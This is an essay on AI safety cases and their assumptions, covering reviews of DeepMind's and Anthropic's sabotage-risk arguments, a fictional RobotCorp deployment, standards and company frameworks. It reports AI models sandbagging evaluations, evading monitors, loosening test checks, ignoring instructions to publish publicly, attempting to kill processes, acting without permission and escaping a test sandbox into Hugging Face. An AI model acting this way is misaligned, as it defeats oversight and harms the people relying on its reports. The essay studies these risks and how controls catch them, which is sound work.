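The reviewers' appendix briefly mentions a better counter-example. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after its trader Jérôme Kerviel hid enormous unauthorised bets behind fictitious trades. He acted deliberately and covertly, and the loss was far above $1 billion. DeepMind could still say that Kerviel was one of the few people who are exceptionally stealthy. No example could count against the premise unless "top human-level stealth" has a definition that people can apply before the damage is done.

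DeepMind cited expert consensus for its premise about situational awareness, and the reviewers checked the sources. A 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but does not specify how much. A paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues makes a similar connection, but also discusses alignment failures that don't require situational awareness. The reviewers concluded that situational awareness matters for safety and comes in degrees, and that nobody had shown "basic" awareness to be the right threshold.

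They also described ways a model could do harm without meeting DeepMind's requirements. A misaligned model helping maintain safety software might slightly loosen the pass mark in a test, which could let a more capable successor pass months later. A researcher might also mistakenly give an agent too many permissions. These scenarios came from brainstorming, so they are evidence that DeepMind's list of dangers was incomplete, but not that any of the scenarios is likely.

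### How strongly the tests support the claims

DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests included removing traces of an action, getting forbidden content past a monitor and influencing a person's decision. Most of the situational awareness tests checked whether the model would notice and remove a restriction that kept it from finishing a task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most demanding stealth tests and generally failed the situational awareness tests.

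The reviewers weighed these results as Assurance 2.0 recommends. They had five grades to choose from, ranging from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and used only two for the main claims:

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would require | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on these tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak |
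| The model fails the tests of situational awareness | Moderate |
| A model that fails these tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The results give only moderate support to a claim about the results themselves, because DeepMind tested few people for comparison and warned that their scores should be taken "with a pinch of salt". The reviewers judged that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the case and that two others gave weak evidence against it. In one of the tests that gave evidence against the case, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35 and 56 per cent of the time, though the reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth.

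Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one idea, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model might fail them because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, even if it has strong situational awareness. Most of the tests took place in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up over weeks of work.

The reviewers' most serious objection is that the model may have failed on purpose. A model needs some situational awareness to realise that a test is worth failing, so arguing that it lacked this awareness assumes what the test was supposed to show. Balesni and colleagues warned against this circular argument in 2024. They suggested that developers could instead monitor the model for signs that it intends to underperform, train it on examples of the best possible performance to make deliberate failure harder, or test a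 series of gradually more capable models and investigate any unexpected drop. The reviewers found that DeepMind had acknowledged the problem but had not applied any such measure. That leaves the result uncertain, but it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro deliberately underperformed.

The reviewers gave no numerical scores, because the likelihoods would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two members who did the grading found the exercise useful as a discipline but said the grades themselves were not directly useful. The reviewers' complaints about the form of the case, such as its "either/or" argument, deserve less weight, since the logic is valid if the first premise is true.

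DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end of the project, but the published review includes no answer to these criticisms.

### The same model at RobotCorp

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's case for a fictional customer, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in car factories and biology laboratories. The company's chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Four people played the company's experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks.

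DeepMind's safety case did not carry over to RobotCorp, even though the model was the same. DeepMind could make assumptions about oversight inside its own company, but a customer buys the model without that oversight. The level of acceptable harm was also far too high for RobotCorp, which could not tolerate a single death. A model that cannot secretly cause $1 billion of damage might still write one faulty instruction that makes a robot arm hit somebody.

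| | DeepMind's case | RobotCorp's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable harm | "Severe harm", which the reviewers took to start at $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties | More than $10 million in losses, any death, or more than one casualty |
| Users | Unspecified staff at DeepMind or Google | RobotCorp's product developers |
| Oversight | Assumed to work as well on AI systems as on employees | Specific checks that must catch a set share of sabotage attempts |
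| Period | About four months, with no measurable conditions | Three months, with new checks whenever the model, its supporting software or its permissions change |
| Decision | Unclear | Whether to keep paying for the development of controls |

RobotCorp's team withdrew the assumption that oversight works equally well on people and AI systems. They argued that it gave the company no protection because nobody could measure whether it was true, though they had no proof that it was false. They replaced it with a testable claim about an imagined adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole review process, and can spread an attack over any number of changes, but cannot alter the checking tools or the records. To test the claim, engineers would plant harmful changes of this kind and measure what share the checks caught.

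The planned checks do not depend on a human outsmarting the agent. Every change must match an approved request, and several tools with different blind spots examine each change. Another tool looks at all the agent's changes together, in case the agent has split an attack into harmless-looking parts. Two people review any change that affects safety, at first without seeing the agent's explanation. If harmful code gets through anyway, physical limits on the robot are supposed to prevent injury.

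The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Barrett and colleagues allocate half of this risk to human malice, a quarter to honest mistakes by the agent and a quarter, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. They admit they have no derivation for the overall figure. The draft also allocates all of the scheming risk to faults in the robots' software, leaving none for harm the agent might do through RobotCorp's own systems, such as its finances.

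The draft does not yet say what share of sabotage attempts the checks must catch, but an invented example shows what it might take. Suppose that the agent makes one attempt, and that the robot's physical limits fail to stop 1 in 100 of the harmful changes that get through. To keep the risk below 1 in 40,000, the checks may miss at most

(1/40,000) / (1/100) = 1/400,

so they must catch 99.75 per cent of attempts. By the zero-failure rule, engineers would have to plant about 1,200 harmful changes and catch every one to support this figure with 95 per cent confidence. If the agent made ten independent attempts, they would need about 12,000. Even then, the result would hold only if the planted changes were at least as hard to catch as the agent's own.

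None of the evidence for the new checks exists yet. RobotCorp's team therefore changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep funding the controls, a decision the company can reverse at any time. This was sensible, but it means the exercise doesn't show that RobotCorp could ever deploy the agent safely. The team also didn't compare the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity. Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both papers, so the RobotCorp exercise isn't an independent check on their review.

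Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply a safety case for the model as a component, listing the conditions a customer must meet for its claims to hold. They say developers do not do this now, so every customer has to work out its own controls. They think a true inability case would be very useful, but expect that such cases will probably no longer work for the most capable systems.

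### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Barrett's reviewers worked mainly from what DeepMind had published. METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on *sabotage risk*, the risk that a misaligned model's actions contribute to a catastrophe.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". The claim covered internal and public use, and extended to future models within a stated scope. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the planned public redactions, along with other materials, so METR could judge the complete argument and see what public readers would miss.

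METR next reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, in two rounds. It assessed a version dated 11 February 2026 and a revised one it received on 3 March, and published both reviews with an explanation of the differences. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version, and promised an updated review if other changes affected its opinion. DeepMind's case went through only one round of criticism, and Barrett's reviewers say they could have rejected it early and asked for the missing information if they had been in closer contact with the company.

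Despite its access, METR disagreed with Anthropic in a review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possible danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before it could fully automate it. This resembles the criticism of DeepMind's first premise, since in both cases the developer had tested for a high level of ability and the reviewers thought a lower one might be enough to be dangerous.

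METR limited that review to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and stated that it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

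## How standards, laws and company frameworks treat assumptions

Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to give customers a safety case for the model, along with the conditions each customer must meet. Suppliers of car parts already do something similar. Most rules for frontier AI handle assumptions differently, depending on whether they require a company to follow a process, show that its product has some property, or argue that the product is safe.

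A process rule might require the company behind the coding assistant to assess the risks before every release. The people who carry out the assessment then make the case-specific assumptions, and an inspector may check only that the assessment took place. A rule could instead prescribe a property, such as at most one piece of insecure code in 1,000 test tasks. Whoever designed that test would already have assumed that it would be informative about assistants that did not exist yet. A rule that requires an argument lets the company choose its own tests but requires it to write down why they are enough, so a reviewer can look for the assumptions.

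### A part certified without its car

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. The firm that makes a brake-pedal sensor often does not know which cars will use it, so the standard allows the firm to develop the sensor as a *safety element out of context*. The supplier assumes what the car will require of the sensor and how the rest of the car will behave. It designs and checks the sensor against those assumptions and gives them to the carmaker in writing. The carmaker must then confirm that the assumptions hold in the actual car.

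Suppose the supplier assumes that a wrong reading becomes dangerous after 50 milliseconds and that the car's computer needs 20 milliseconds to switch to a backup, so the supplier designs the sensor to report its own faults within 30 milliseconds. The carmaker then measures its computer and finds that the switch takes 35 milliseconds. A fault could now last 65 milliseconds, even though the supplier's evidence about the sensor is still valid. The carmaker can speed up its computer, ask for a faster sensor, or show that this car tolerates the longer delay.

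An AI developer could sell a model on the same terms, but the customer would find it harder to confirm the assumptions. A carmaker can measure how long a computer takes to respond, but a company that buys a language model cannot so easily check whether its users resemble the ones the developer assumed, or whether its own software gives the model an ability that the developer never tested.

ISO 21448 covers harm that a car can cause when nothing in it is broken, such as when a camera works as designed but misses a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers define the conditions in which an automated function is supposed to work, such as road types, speeds and weather, and look for events within those conditions that could make it behave dangerously. They also consider foreseeable misuse by drivers. They can redesign the function to handle the dangerous scenarios they find. They also need evidence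 from road tests and simulations that undiscovered ones are rare enough, and that evidence depends on the tests resembling real driving.

Limiting the conditions in which a system is used can make an assumption true. In Srivastava's example, engineers tested a self-driving car on data with hardly any snow. If self-driving were disabled in snow, the missing tests would matter much less, provided the car's sensors could recognise snow. AI developers do something similar when they restrict a model to approved customers. But although a car's sensors can detect snow, a model may be unable to distinguish a request for a phishing email from any other request.

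UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for driving performance. Developers work through long lists of topics that the case has to cover, and an independent assessor checks the result. They also choose *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that can show that a claim in the case no longer holds. For example, if the case assumes that pedestrians step out in front of the car no more than once in 1,000 miles, the developer has to keep counting how often this happens. The list of topics is the same for every product, but developers address them with claims and evidence specific to their own.

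### Certifying how a company manages risk

ISO 31000 is a general guide to risk management for organisations of any kind. Under it, an organisation decides what the assessment will cover, describes the context and sets criteria for how much risk it will accept before it identifies or analyses any risks. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the same process to AI and adds guidance on matters such as the quality of training data. The organisation makes case-specific assumptions when it describes the context, for example that professional programmers will read the code an AI assistant writes. Both documents offer guidance instead of requirements, so an auditor cannot certify a company against them.

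ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for a company's *AI management system*, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. Companies can obtain certificates for meeting these requirements. Among other things, an auditor checks that the company has considered its context, assessed the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and reviewed how well its procedures work. The certificate does not certify any model as safe.

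Two companies could therefore sell the same coding assistant on opposite assumptions, one that programmers will read every line of its code and the other that nobody will, and both could hold the same certificate if they followed their procedures. The certificate is still useful because a company with good procedures keeps records, and some assumptions about training can't be supported without them.

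The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to asking for a list of assumptions. In the "map" part of its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), an organisation documents what the system is for, where people will use it, and its own assumptions about the system's uses and risks. In the "measure" part, it records how far its results might not hold under other conditions. The framework is voluntary. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, and nobody outside it has to check whether its assumptions are true.

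### Certifying performance in a defined domain

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, assesses both AI systems and the organisations that build them. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes the audit catalogue that the company has been developing since 2019 with researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz. The method starts with a precise statistical definition of the *application domain*, the situations in which the system will be used. A statistical test on independent samples from that domain must then show that the system reaches a minimum level of performance, which depends on the risk.

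The domain matters because a system has no error rate by itself. Schweighofer and colleagues give the standard definition of the expected loss of a model *f*:

*R*(*f*) = ∫ *p*(*x*) ∫ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) *p*(*y* | *x*) d*y* d*x*.

Here *p*(*x*) is how likely the input *x* is, *p*(*y* | *x*) is how likely *y* is to be the right answer to it, and *L* measures how bad it is to answer *f*(*x*) when the right answer is *y*. The probabilities describe the domain, so we cannot learn them by examining the model.

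Take an invented system that looks for cracks in photographs of railway track. It misjudges 1 per cent of photographs of dry track and 10 per cent of photographs of wet track, and the highest acceptable error rate is 3 per cent. On a line where a tenth of the photographs show wet track, the error rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

If auditors drew 1,000 photographs at random and found 19 mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 2.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and the system would pass. On a line where half the photographs show wet track, the same system has an error rate of 5.5 per cent and would almost certainly fail. The certificate for the drier line is no longer justified once more than 22 per cent of the photographs show wet track, and the railway can monitor that share.

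Audits have found problems with this sort of assumption. The common pitfalls that Schweighofer and colleagues list include inadequate definitions of the domain, a lack of controls for changes in the data, and *data leakage*, in which information from the test data gets into the model's development and makes the results look too good.

Every part of this method is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. The developer would have to estimate how likely each kind of request is, even though customers keep finding new uses. Many requests have no single right answer to put into the formula. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the possible inputs and outputs of capable AI systems are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system.

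The main difficulty, more than the number of possible prompts, is that they do not come from a stable source. There are also far more possible photographs of railway track than anyone could test, but a random sample is enough because the photographs come from a fairly stable source. A developer could sample last month's prompts and certify the model for that domain, which would cover ordinary use reasonably well but give little assurance against an attacker who invented a new kind of prompt this month.

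Certifying a single application, such as a coding assistant for one bank's payment software, makes the domain much easier to define. But someone then has to repeat the work for every other application of the same model.

### Conditions in the EU's code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is for companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose *systemic risk*. Under the AI Act, systemic risks are those that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market. The code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

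Signatories send a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. In it, they must justify why the risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must also explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into larger systems. If the AI Office thinks a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version with the justification and the conditions without delay.

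Other duties in the code correspond fairly well to the five assumptions that almost any safety test needs:

| Assumption | Related duty or provision in the code |
|---|---|
| The testers drew out the model's full capability | The company describes how it tried to do so and adds a safety margin in case it fell short |
| The test tasks resemble real use | The company updates the report if developments materially undermine the tests as a guide to behaviour outside them |
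| The tested system is the one people will use | The company updates the report when the model, its tools or its uses change materially, and before release if it made the change deliberately |
| The scorer is right | The company explains its scoring and supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| The model does not behave differently because it is being tested | The code counts underperforming in a recognised test as deception and suggests measuring and reducing the model's ability to evade oversight |

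Five samples can reveal a badly broken scorer but will often miss a slightly faulty one. If a scorer misjudges 5 per cent of tasks, there is a 77 per cent chance that five random samples will contain none of its mistakes. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

The duty to state conditions goes further than anything in ISO/IEC 42001 because it applies to a particular model. How much it achieves depends on how precisely companies write the conditions. For the small model in the inability argument, a company could write "The justification fails if the model becomes dangerous", which nobody can use. It could also write "The justification fails if the model, with any publicly available tools, solves one of the 40 practice tasks", which an outsider could test. The code requires a company's risk levels to be measurable but does not require the same of these conditions. The reviewers of DeepMind's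 safety case complained about this gap.

The company must also update its report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, whether or not it listed that event in advance. This requirement partly covers conditions that nobody foresaw. For example, a serious incident involving a similar model from another company could be enough to require an update. For its most capable models, the company must generally also send an updated report at least every six months.

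### Models judged similarly safe

A company can avoid some of this work by comparing its model with a reference model. If the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk, the company need not give independent evaluators free access to it after release to look for that risk. If this is true of every risk the company has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly update and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, need not publish a summary of its Model Report. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the company is also exempt from the rule that outside evaluators must test the model, and similarity is judged partly on comparable benchmark performance.

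Inferring that one model is safe because another is requires a reason to think the two are alike in the ways that matter. Two AI models with the same benchmark scores might be more like Norton's samples of wax than his samples of bismuth, because they could differ in how readily they refuse a dangerous request, for example, or one of them might have recognised the benchmark. The code defines a "similar model" as one that the company has *assumed*, based on the information available to it, to have materially similar capabilities, tendencies and opportunities to act.

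The exemption also removes some of the best ways to discover that the assumption is false. Outside evaluators with access to the model might notice a difference that the benchmarks missed, and readers of a public summary might ask about it. But competent evaluators are scarce, and repeating every test after a minor update would take time they could spend on a model with new abilities. The European Commission code still requires the company to explain in its Model Report how both models meet the criteria, and to update that report if new evidence undermines the justification, so the AI Office can check the comparison even when the public cannot.

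### How company frameworks state their assumptions

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) graded the 12 frameworks published by then against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

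One criterion is whether the company states the assumptions behind its *assurance processes*, the measures meant to show that a model will not cause harm even if it has dangerous abilities. Stelling and colleagues give as examples the assumptions that the model is not secretly underperforming and that its written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. For full marks, the company must also test its assumptions and report how confident it is in them.

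| Company | Stating assumptions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 20% |
| Meta | 25% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 10% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 33% |
| G42 | 10% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 18% |
| Amazon | 10% | 18% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| xAI | 0% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 16% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 8% |

A score of 10 per cent means the company barely mentions the matter. Google DeepMind scored 50 per cent because it acknowledged that assurance processes depend on assumptions, such as how a model tends to behave, but did not list the assumptions for each process. Meta scored 25 per cent for acknowledging, less directly, that a deceptive model could make test results unreliable.

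The two companies with the best overall scores did poorly here, and it cost them almost nothing. Under the study's weights, the criterion makes up a fifth of the score for assurance processes, which is 30 per cent of one half of one of four equal parts:

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.75 per cent of the total.

A company that went from 0 to 100 per cent on stating its assumptions would gain less than one point overall.

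Other parts of the frameworks give some assumptions more attention. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 per cent, and Anthropic and Microsoft 75 per cent each, for explaining why their testers would draw out as much capability as a real attacker could, while five companies scored zero. Hardly any framework deals with changes outside the model, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper ways to get more out of it. Google DeepMind scored 50 per cent and Meta 25 per cent for monitoring such changes, and the other ten companies scored 10 per cent or less.

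The grades measure what the frameworks contain and cannot show how careful the companies are. Stelling and colleagues did not count model cards or research papers, and a company may exceed its framework's commitments or fall short of them. For instance, Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk set out much of its reasoning for METR to examine, but they are separate from its framework. Stelling and several co-authors disclose that they worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework. They also say another reasonable evaluator might have given some different scores.

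### What the newer frameworks changed

Anthropic's grade of 10 per cent is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Version 3 came out in February 2026, after the grading period. Stelling and colleagues did not grade it, but they note that it moved away from the company's earlier commitments to pause unilaterally.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is newer than, and separate from, its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. OpenAI designed the newer framework to meet California's law on frontier AI and to serve as the company's public summary under the EU code. In it, OpenAI promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The wording closely follows the EU code, so OpenAI seems to have promised at least to write these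 conditions down because of the code. The conditions would belong in the justification for each model, and the promise's usefulness will depend on their quality.

The new framework also contains an unusual case-specific baseline. A model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the standard from weakening as newer models become common, because a company cannot argue that its model adds little to what is already available. Stelling and colleagues found that the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks allowed this sort of argument by letting each company consider its competitors' behaviour when judging its own safeguards.

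The tiers for loss of control are harder to apply. A model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. But a model with that ability might hide it during the evaluation, and OpenAI would then place the model in the first tier. OpenAI treats a single attempt to draw out a model's capability as a minimum, and says it has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. This helps if testers have some reason for suspicion, but a model that hid its abilities well would not give them one. OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

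OpenAI's two frameworks also define severe harm differently. In the new one, a severe incident involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Stelling and colleagues report that the Preparedness Framework's definition requires thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An accident whose only harm was 500 deaths would count as severe under the new framework but not under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the definitions may differ because one framework is for legal duties and the other is for its own practices. Anyone who reads that a model's risk of severe harm is acceptable therefore needs to know which definition applies.

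### What California enforces

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law therefore relies heavily on the standard each company sets for itself.

An outside audit can have the same limitation. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic and G42 had firmly committed to having third parties review whether they complied with their frameworks. Such a review can establish that a company ran the tests it promised. But if the framework assumes that a model would not underperform on purpose, an auditor who checks only compliance will not test that assumption.

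Enforcing a company's own promises may also discourage precise ones. Suppose one developer promises to keep the success rate of attempts to bypass its safeguards below 1 per cent, and another promises "appropriate safeguards". If attackers succeed 1.5 per cent of the time against both, the first developer has broken its promise, while the second can argue that it has not. The first is therefore at greater risk of a fine, even though it told the public more. Stelling and colleagues found no framework with a measurable threshold for safeguards of this kind, but most of those frameworks predate the law, so the law cannot be the main reason they lack one.

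A company can also drop a threshold before it becomes inconvenient. xAI's draft framework set specific limits for dangerous capabilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, omitted them. Stelling and colleagues cite an analysis by AI Lab Watch, a site that rates AI companies, which found that Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's limits in tests of hacking ability. This does not prove that xAI removed the limits because of Grok 4, and outsiders could raise that possibility only because the draft contained numbers.

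### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case arguments

Supporters of fixed thresholds can point to that episode. With a fixed number, others can see when a company weakens its standards, and a regulator can compare two companies without first working through two long arguments. The number also commits the company before it has a finished product to sell. A company that judges each case on its merits will usually do so when a delay would be most expensive. Stelling and colleagues found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" were common in the frameworks, often at the points where a company would have to decide whether to stop.

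One argument against fixed thresholds is that nobody knows where to set them. Navaie argues that AI alignment cannot adopt a limit like aviation's one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, because it lacks records of past failures, clear definitions of how a system can fail, and conditions that stay the same long enough to measure a failure rate. Navaie would instead require stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. Some critics add that rigid commitments can distort a company's risk assessment. A team that knows a high score will halt a release has a reason to look for flaws in the test.

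Navaie's principle is sensible, but it does not define how strong the evidence must be for a regulator to accept it. Two companies could both claim to have matched their evidence to the severity of the harm and still reach opposite decisions about the same model, and without a figure it would be hard to show that either was wrong. The lack of good failure rates is also a better argument against a threshold for the probability of disaster than against one for something testers can observe, such as whether a model can break into a simulated network without help.

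The European Commission's code combines the two approaches. For each of its main risks, a company must define measurable tiers based largely on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must then argue that using those tiers keeps the risk acceptable. Each company chooses its own tiers, so a regulator still can't assume that two companies' second tiers mean the same thing.

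There has to be a safety margin between a model's test result and the next tier, and its size depends on the case. The code tells companies to allow for later improvements in capability, tests that failed to draw out everything the model could do, and safeguards that people manage to get around. Suppose the dangerous tier starts at 80 per cent on some test and the model scores 63. A 10-point margin would be far too small if a different harness could raise that score by 37 points, as one did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. The developer could find this out only by trying better harnesses on the model.

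Fixed thresholds seem more defensible as alarms than as certificates of safety. If a model crosses one, the company has to stop and investigate, and everybody benefits from knowing the number in advance. Staying below the threshold shows that the model is safe only if the test measures the right thing, the testers drew out the model's full abilities and the margin is large enough. Those premises need an argument about the particular model. OpenAI roughly follows this pattern. It sets score levels before testing and makes a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has reached a tier. But the company can also use that judgment to overrule the alarm, so an outsider would want it to publish its reasons whenever it does.

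People outside the company also need to check such arguments, and the research behind them may itself have had little checking. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment. Nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. One person classified all the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Even then, most of the claims that a developer might cite in a safety case would not have been independently checked.

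## What happens when an assumption proves false

Few outsiders have checked the research that safety cases rely on, so some assumptions will probably prove false after a developer has acted on them. The developer needs a way to notice this and a plan for responding. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that they had been wrong about their own tests.

### Keeping a safety case valid

The simplest precaution is to give the safety case an expiry date. Once that date passes, the developer must review the argument or stop relying on it, even if nothing seems to have gone wrong. The main advantage of a fixed date is that nobody has to foresee what will change. DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was meant to last about four months, and RobotCorp's draft allows three.

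Setting a date for new checks doesn't help if the developer replaces the model sooner. Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the newer model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Anyone who had extended the old safety case to the new model by assuming that later versions behave at least as well would have been wrong. RobotCorp's draft avoids this mistake by also requiring new checks whenever the model changes.

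Between reviews, a developer can monitor *indicators*, which are measurements that should change if a particular assumption becomes false. Makers of self-driving cars already do this under UL 4600, and *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes doing the same for AI. In a *dynamic safety case*, software links indicators to the claims that depend on them, so a bad reading shows people which parts of the argument to revise. Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to a template for a safety case about cyberattacks. They warned that the initial argument still has to be right, especially if the possible harm is severe. OpenAI has since built a good deal of monitoring that could supply such readings, though mostly in response to incidents.

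A *trigger* is a reading or event that obliges the developer to act. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a social media post that shares a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The developer's response team could consult the safety case to see whether it already allows for such a jailbreak or whether the safeguards need improving.

As with a fixed threshold, it helps to decide in advance what to do if an assumption proves false. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises in which a company agrees to delay a model that has a certain dangerous capability until certain protections are in place. People can agree to such a promise while disagreeing about how soon the capability will arrive. These promises concern what a model can do, but a company could make the same kind of promise about an assumption.

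### One assumption, from indicator to action

Suppose that the company with the coding assistant has 1,000 clean tests, which limit the rate of insecure code to 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The safety case adds that programmers read all the code and catch at least 90 per cent of the insecure pieces. If both claims are true, the share of insecure code that reaches customers is at most

0.3% × 10% = 0.03%,

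or 3 pieces in 10,000. The catch rate could easily fall after release, since people who see good code every day may stop reading it closely. The company could monitor it like this:

| Step | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Programmers catch at least 90 per cent of insecure code |
| Indicator | Each month, the company plants 100 realistic flaws in the assistant's code, counts how many the programmers miss, and removes those before release |
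| Trigger | The programmers miss 16 or more |
| Action | A second programmer must read all new code at once, and the company has 14 days to find the cause and revise the safety case |

If the true catch rate is still 90 per cent, the trigger will go off by chance in about 4 per cent of months, or roughly once every two years. If the rate falls to 80 per cent, twice as much insecure code could reach customers, and the trigger will go off in 87 per cent of months. A trigger of 11 misses would be more sensitive, but it would also go off in 42 per cent of months when nothing was wrong, and staff would soon ignore it.

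Like RobotCorp's planned test, this indicator works only if the planted flaws are at least as hard to spot as the assistant's own.

### Tests that were shorter than the work

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that pre-deployment evaluations had not revealed. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but it followed a benchmark's instructions instead and published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and later used it in their own entries, which pausing the model could not undo.

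The failed assumption was that the test tasks resembled the tasks in use. Earlier models usually stopped when they met an obstacle, while this model kept trying. A long run also let it take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

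That judgement looks generous in at least one case. The model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. thezvi argues that an incident should count from the moment a model intends or attempts it, even if the attempt fails. This is the better rule for keeping a safety case up to date, because a failed attempt is as much evidence about the model's behaviour as a successful one and does less harm.

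A written safety case would probably have exposed this assumption, because somebody would have had to state that the test tasks were about as long as the real ones. A reviewer could then have compared the two lengths before anyone used the model. The comparison would not have predicted what the model would do with the extra time. OpenAI found that out by starting with few users and watching them closely, a sensible way to introduce a model it did not fully understand.

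### Test environments that were not isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an evaluation and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, the models reached the internet, exploited vulnerabilities and accessed a limited amount of private data. OpenAI called it the most severe incident of its kind to date.

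The failed assumption was containment, meaning that whatever the models did during the test would stay inside the test environment. This assumption concerns whether the test is safe to run, whereas most assumptions about testing concern what a result means. A safety case for the models' release would have come too late, because the harm happened before any decision about release.

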